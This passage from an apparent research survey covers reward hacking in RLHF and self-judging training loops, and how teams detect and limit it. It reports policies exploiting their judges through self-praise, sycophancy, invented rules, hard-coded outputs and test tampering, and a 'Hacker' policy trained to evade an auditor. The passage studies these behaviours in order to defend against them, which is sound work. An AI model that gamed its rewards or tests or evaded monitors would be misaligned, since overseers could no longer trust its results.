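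*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found a similar pattern. The researchers trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds, retraining a small scalar reward model each time on fresh labels from a gold evaluator. The most reliable approach was to restart from the original policy each round and train the reward model on the labels from all rounds to date. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, although most methods gained little after the third round.

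Policies that continued from the previous round did worse. Their gold scores fell again in the second round and did not recover, even though the reward model had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which leaves later rounds with fewer distinct answers to learn from. A restarted policy, though, has to relearn whatever it had gained.

### Self-judging that stalls or gets worse

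Repeated self-judging can lose its training signal without the answers getting worse. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the original self-rewarding method for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The winning and losing answers in the DPO pairs became too alike to provide much training signal, with the winner's lead, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, shrinking to about a ninth of its original size.

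In a modified version, the losing answer could also come from the starting model if that model had written a worse one. This kept the two answers further apart. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard:

| Benchmark and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, original method | 6.0 | 11.0 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, starting model's answers included | 6.0 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 27.2 | 29.1 |
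| Arena-Hard, original method | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Arena-Hard, starting model's answers included | 6.3 | 8.1 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 13.4 |

The original method's Arena-Hard score drops in the last round, but the drop is within the margin of error, so it suggests a plateau at most. A language model graded both benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect that model's grading preferences.

Results on problems with known answers are less encouraging. Five rounds of self-judging did not make Zhou's school maths policy more accurate. Rewarding it for correct answers instead raised accuracy by about three points without inflating the judge's scores, so the problem came from the judge rather than the training algorithm.

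Training a policy on rewards derived from its own answers can also make it much worse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded each answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's answers to the same question. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward suddenly jumped and accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The model had learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were correct.

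*RLSR* (2025) reports a milder outcome. A 7-billion-parameter model improved by 8% on integration problems when a frozen copy of itself served as the judge, then levelled off. The researchers suspect that the frozen judge limited further gains and suggest updating it. This might help, but an updated judge would need reliable new labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that self-training mainly made models more confident in solutions they could already produce, and that the largest gains came from a final round with correct labels.

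*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more optimistic result, proving that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks with each round. However, the reward in this analysis is the model's own confidence in an answer. The early rounds make the model more stable without using any outside preference, so the result doesn't rule out the model settling on confident mistakes.

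### Self-judging that improves

Some self-judging loops work, often because something else limits the damage from a wrong verdict. In *StraTA* (2026), an agent marks which of its own steps were mistakes. Its agreement with GPT-5.5 on these marks rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. But the marks had only a small weight in the reward, which depended mostly on whether the agent completed its task.

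The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also finds that, across many systems, improvement is strongest where an external check, such as a proof checker, decides what counts as progress. It describes an experiment without training in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The answers changed less and less, but a single verification step in the third round made the changes larger again.

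The policy's accuracy matters too. A judge can overstate the share of correct answers by no more than the share that are wrong:

$$\text{judge's pass rate} - \text{accuracy} \le 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Zhou's largest gap, about 74 points, occurred when the policy had to answer without reasoning and was right only about 20% of the time. When a policy of the same size could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap was about 9 points. Chance also plays a part, since in five runs with a Gemma model that judged itself, the judge's scores became inflated in three and stayed level in two.

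Other successes are harder to explain this way. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on open-ended questions with itself as the judge, and the policy did almost as well as it did with judges of 7 to 30 billion parameters. In RLLM's maths experiments, by contrast, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge learned almost nothing from training on its own model's solutions. The two studies used different tasks and ways of computing the reward, so comparing them doesn't show how capable a model must be to judge itself.

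*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge answers about images, using data the model generated itself. Its benchmark scores rose by about 10% in the first round and 3% in each of the next three. These gains are in static accuracy, and the study doesn't show whether a policy trained against the later judges would also improve.

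## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during a run

The training reward can rise both when the policy improves and when it exploits its judge, so a team needs other evidence to tell which is happening. Researchers can compare whole runs afterwards, but a team training a model has to decide during the run whether to continue it, stop it or replace the judge.

### What a team can measure

The most direct check is a held-out evaluator, like the gold evaluators in earlier experiments. If the training reward rises while the held-out score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge. If both rise, the policy may still be exploiting both judges. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the policy used invented rules to exploit both, and the held-out score jumped late in training. A sudden rise is therefore as suspicious as a fall.

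Evaluators from other model families are less likely to share the training judge's mistakes. However, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of evaluators from three companies and could not rule out failures that the panel shared with the training judges. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of quality because the judges may be making the same mistake.

Length and repetition are very easy to measure. Answers shrank to a stock phrase in one run described earlier and nearly tripled in length in another. A team should also count phrases that recur across prompts, to catch repetition like the shared opening line in Raychev and colleagues' experiments. Length is harder to interpret, because a longer answer may just be more complete.

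The size of the training gradient is another signal of reward hacking that takes little compute to track. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the gradient grew when a policy began to exploit a small judge, but cautions that this signal could be misleading with some reward functions.

People reading samples can find problems that nobody thought to measure, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the invented rules. If a share $q$ of answers contains an exploit, the chance of seeing at least one among $n$ random answers is

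$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If an exploit appears in 3% of answers, reading 20 answers at random gives a 46% chance of seeing it at least once, and reading 100 gives a 95% chance. Exploits tend to appear among the highest-scoring answers, so reading those first should help. The reader still has to recognise the exploit, which is difficult when it looks like ordinary politeness.

### Planting a bias to test detectors

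Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows exactly when hacking began in an ordinary run. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting the flaw themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against a rubric and a second checks only for a chosen feature. The reward is

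$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5. The features were particular words or phrases, a rigid format, a friendly tone and self-praise. The researchers planted one at a time while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on either instruction-following or medical questions. The policy came to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs.

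The onset is the first step at which the feature is common both in the policy's answers overall and among those with nearly the maximum score. The average gap between total and clean reward is the bonus size $\alpha$ times the share of answers that earn the bonus, so with $\alpha = 0.5$, a gap of 0.1 means that 20% of answers have the feature. Three thresholds for this gap and four for the high-scoring answers give 12 candidate onsets. The most frequent one is the reference onset, and the range shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds.

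| Task and planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Medical, phrase | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Instructions, word | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Medical, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |
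| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful answers contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.54. Features with higher ratios generally became dominant sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with the successful answers they appeared in. This is a rough pattern from only six runs, but a team could calculate the ratio for a suspected bias early in training.

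The exploits also damaged the policy. The policy trained with the self-praise bias scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the one trained with the clean judge alone. The biased policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so that benchmark would not have revealed the damage.

RHDA, the detector Wang and colleagues built, is a language-model agent that reads saved prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, searches for patterns with statistical tools, and compares stages of training. It has no access to the clean reward or the bonus. Its six dates were off by an average of 20 steps, and four fell within the reference range. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps with the same underlying model as RHDA and by 46 with Claude Opus, though one run accounts for most of Opus's error.

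The fixed monitor read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. It missed the hacking in half the runs, and showing it the scores did not help. A closing such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in one answer and suspicious only when it spreads to most answers. In the medical self-praise run, Claude Code with the smaller Haiku model mistook longer answers for the hack and dated the onset about 300 steps too early.

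These results show that an agent can date hacking fairly well after a run has ended, but not that it could detect hacking in time during a run, since RHDA had the complete log, including the late stages where the exploit was obvious. The evaluation also covers only the six runs with hacking, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The two runs without hacking could have been used to start measuring it. RHDA also misdiagnosed the "feel free" run as length inflation, although it dated the hacking to within five steps.

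People can recognise these exploits consistently once they know what to look for. Five of the authors, working from a definition of the exploit, labelled 120 answers from four runs without knowing which stage of training each came from. Pairs of them gave the same label 85% of the time. A team facing a new exploit would not have a definition to work from.

### Training a detector against an attacker

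Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a detector to work during the run. Their reward models are scalar, so the results may not carry over to written judgements. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high rewards from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. A small classifier, the Auditor, learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward

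$$r_{\text{gated}} = r \cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets the severity. On 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards, the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, answers with these estimates would keep 79% and 4% of their reward. The reward model itself gave the two groups almost the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), while GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34.

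Among high-reward answers, the Auditor wrongly flagged 4 to 7% of the genuine ones and missed 5 to 9% of the exploits. In another test, its AUC was 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. Error rates as low as those in the first test would require an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the two results must come from different test sets, and a team should probably plan for the lower AUC.

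The table compares defences for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy is the rate at which the policy gives in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Gaming means hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1 | 44.8 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
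| No defence | 67.6 | 79.2 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8 | 66.9 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
| Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

The Auditor reduced exploitation most, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The detection test may be confounded because the genuine answers came from a preference dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising who wrote an answer. The policy results make this less worrying, since an Auditor that rejected everything written by a policy would also have held back useful learning.

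An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit may not recognise another. Transfer was good between sycophancy and excessive length (an AUC of about 0.76), but between either of these and code gaming the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The frozen Auditor also becomes part of the reward, so a policy might learn to evade it during a long training run. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance once the policy trained against it.

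### KL penalties

A KL penalty is the standard defence against reward hacking, but the evidence for it is mixed. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter direct-verdict judge, and reward hacking occurred at every weight, as well as with no penalty.

Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, which controls the equivalent restraint in DPO. Among the evaluations with a recorded KL divergence, the policy's gold rating peaked at 357 with $\beta = 0.1$ and at 1,122 with $\beta = 0.002$, the weakest restraint they tried. That gap implies an expected win rate of about 99% for the less restrained policy. At those peaks, the KL divergence from the starting model was about 0.06 and 0.89, so the strongly restrained policy had hardly changed. Its rating reached about 378 at the final evaluation, which has no recorded KL divergence.

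The sweep does not show that weak regularisation is safe. Its runs ended after 260 steps, but in the main experiment, a policy trained with the default $\beta$ of 0.02 and 4-billion-parameter models peaked at step 420. The sweep may therefore have measured how fast the policies learned and stopped before the worst hacking. The ratings did not rise steadily as $\beta$ fell, since 0.02 slightly outperformed 0.01. The researchers had also smoothed the KL figures.

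A KL penalty did help in other experiments. In *Gradient Regularization*, a policy trained without regularisation on school maths began fooling its 1.5-billion-parameter judge by adding brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, although the paper's own method, which penalises large gradients, gave better final accuracy. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty reduced sycophancy by 14 points but lowered helpfulness by 9.

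The earlier formula for how a bias spreads, in which a bonus $b$ multiplies the odds of a flaw by $e^{b/\beta}$, suggests why the results differ. If an exploit worth one extra point starts in one of every 100,000 answers, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000 and the exploit reaches 18% of answers. With $\beta = 0.2$, the multiplier is about 150 and the exploit reaches only about 0.15%. A penalty can therefore suppress behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, such as strings of brackets, but is much less effective against exploits that resemble ordinary answers. It also equally suppresses a real improvement of the same value and rarity. These figures don't apply directly to GRPO.

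### Stopping early and choosing a judge

If quality rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to keep the policy from before the fall, which requires weights saved near the peak. Raychev and colleagues evaluated their policies every 10 steps, but their surviving training script saved weights only every 50, so the saved version nearest to a peak at step 320 would be 20 steps away. Policies can also swap places in the ratings within 10 steps, so one low score is a poor reason to stop the run.

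*EvalStop* (2026) automates the decision to stop a run by monitoring scores on downstream evaluations. In simulations of a shared training platform with both hacked and healthy runs, 98% of its stops were justified, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy runs. It also cut wasted compute by 22% when reinforcement learning from human feedback made up much of the workload. It has not yet been tested on real training logs. The 98% figure also depends on how common hacking is. If a detector stopped 90% of hacked runs and 1.5% of healthy ones, 98% of its stops would be justified if half the runs were hacked, but only 76% if one in twenty were.

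Any such stopping rule depends on its evaluator. A team following Liu and colleagues' gold scores would have continued training while the policy was refusing harmless requests. A team can measure the self-internalization gap without a judge, but the gap can't reveal what a rubric omits. Rubric Dropout delays the decline, which gives a team more time to notice it.

A team can also save several versions of the judge during its training and keep the one that trains the best policy. In Raychev and colleagues' comparison, a team choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the wrong version. Comparing versions by policy takes a lot of compute, since each of their seven versions needed its own policy run. Short pilot runs take less compute but can miss exploits that appear late. In CHERRL, a 100-step pilot would have ended before hacking began in four of the six hacked runs.

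### Combining and refreshing judges

Combining judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, requiring all three to accept an answer lets through only 0.8% of the wrong ones. If they all make the same mistakes, it still lets through 20%. In Zhou's experiments, judges from three model families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. With independent errors, each would have had to accept about 82% on average, so either they were all very easy to fool or they made many of the same mistakes.

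Requiring unanimity also rejects more good answers. If each of three judges independently rejects 10% of good answers, 27% of good answers fail to get all three votes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system that queries a model several times about an agent's screenshots and requires every verdict to agree, which greatly reduced false positives. Repeating a query removes random errors, but a systematic error will usually recur in every vote.

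Beigi and colleagues report that averaging several reward models reduced sycophancy and gaming slightly more than the KL penalty did, but most of the exploitation remained. Looking for disagreement between reward models has a similar weakness, which they attribute to biases the models share from their training data.

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers did better than averaging in both tests. A team without a Hacker can retrain on fresh answers from its current policy, as long as the labels don't come from the old judge. Wolf and colleagues found that this kind of retraining reduced overoptimisation but never eliminated it. Adding negative examples, as Zhao and colleagues did with near-empty answers, takes less work when the flaw is already known.

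After a team fixes one flaw, the policy may exploit another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and in every case the policy exploited a different pattern. Their exposure score, calculated before training, correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs. A team can therefore use the same audit to look for the next flaw before restarting.

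### An order of checks for a run

1. **Audit the judge and starting policy together.** Calculate the exposure of each known exploit, which predicted the first one in all of Lyu and colleagues' main runs with hacking. Their estimates took 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of what a full run generates. The audit can't find exploits that are missing from the list.
2. **Compare candidate judges by the policies they train.** The more accurate judge trained the worse policy in most of Raychev and colleagues' settings. Use a grader unrelated to any of the candidates, because their gold evaluator resembled the winning type.
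3. **Save the weights at every evaluation.** Many of Raychev and colleagues' policies declined after their peak, and a team can go back only to a version it has kept.
4. **Plot the training reward beside a held-out score from another model family.** Investigate if the two diverge, as they did with Liu and colleagues' direct-verdict judges, or if both suddenly jump, as they did with the reasoning judges.
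5. **Track length and repeated phrases across prompts.** Raychev and colleagues' gold ratings did not reflect the repeated opening line. Treat a change as a reason to read the answers, since length alone misled a detector in CHERRL.
6. **Read about 100 answers, including high-scoring ones, beside answers from early in the run.** Reading exposed the invented rules in Liu and colleagues' best-scoring policy. The comparison over time matters because CHERRL's fixed monitor, which judged each step separately, missed half the runs.
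7. **Date any suspected exploit before choosing a version to keep.** Measure how common the feature is at widely spaced steps, then look more closely where it starts to rise. One early version of RHDA compared only the first and last steps of a run and placed the onset at step 631, when the reference was 116.
8. **Stop, repair the judge and restart from the original policy.** Liu and colleagues found no KL weight that prevented hacking, while restarting was the most reliable option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Repeat the audit first, because all four of Lyu and colleagues' policies found another exploit after a rule blocked one.
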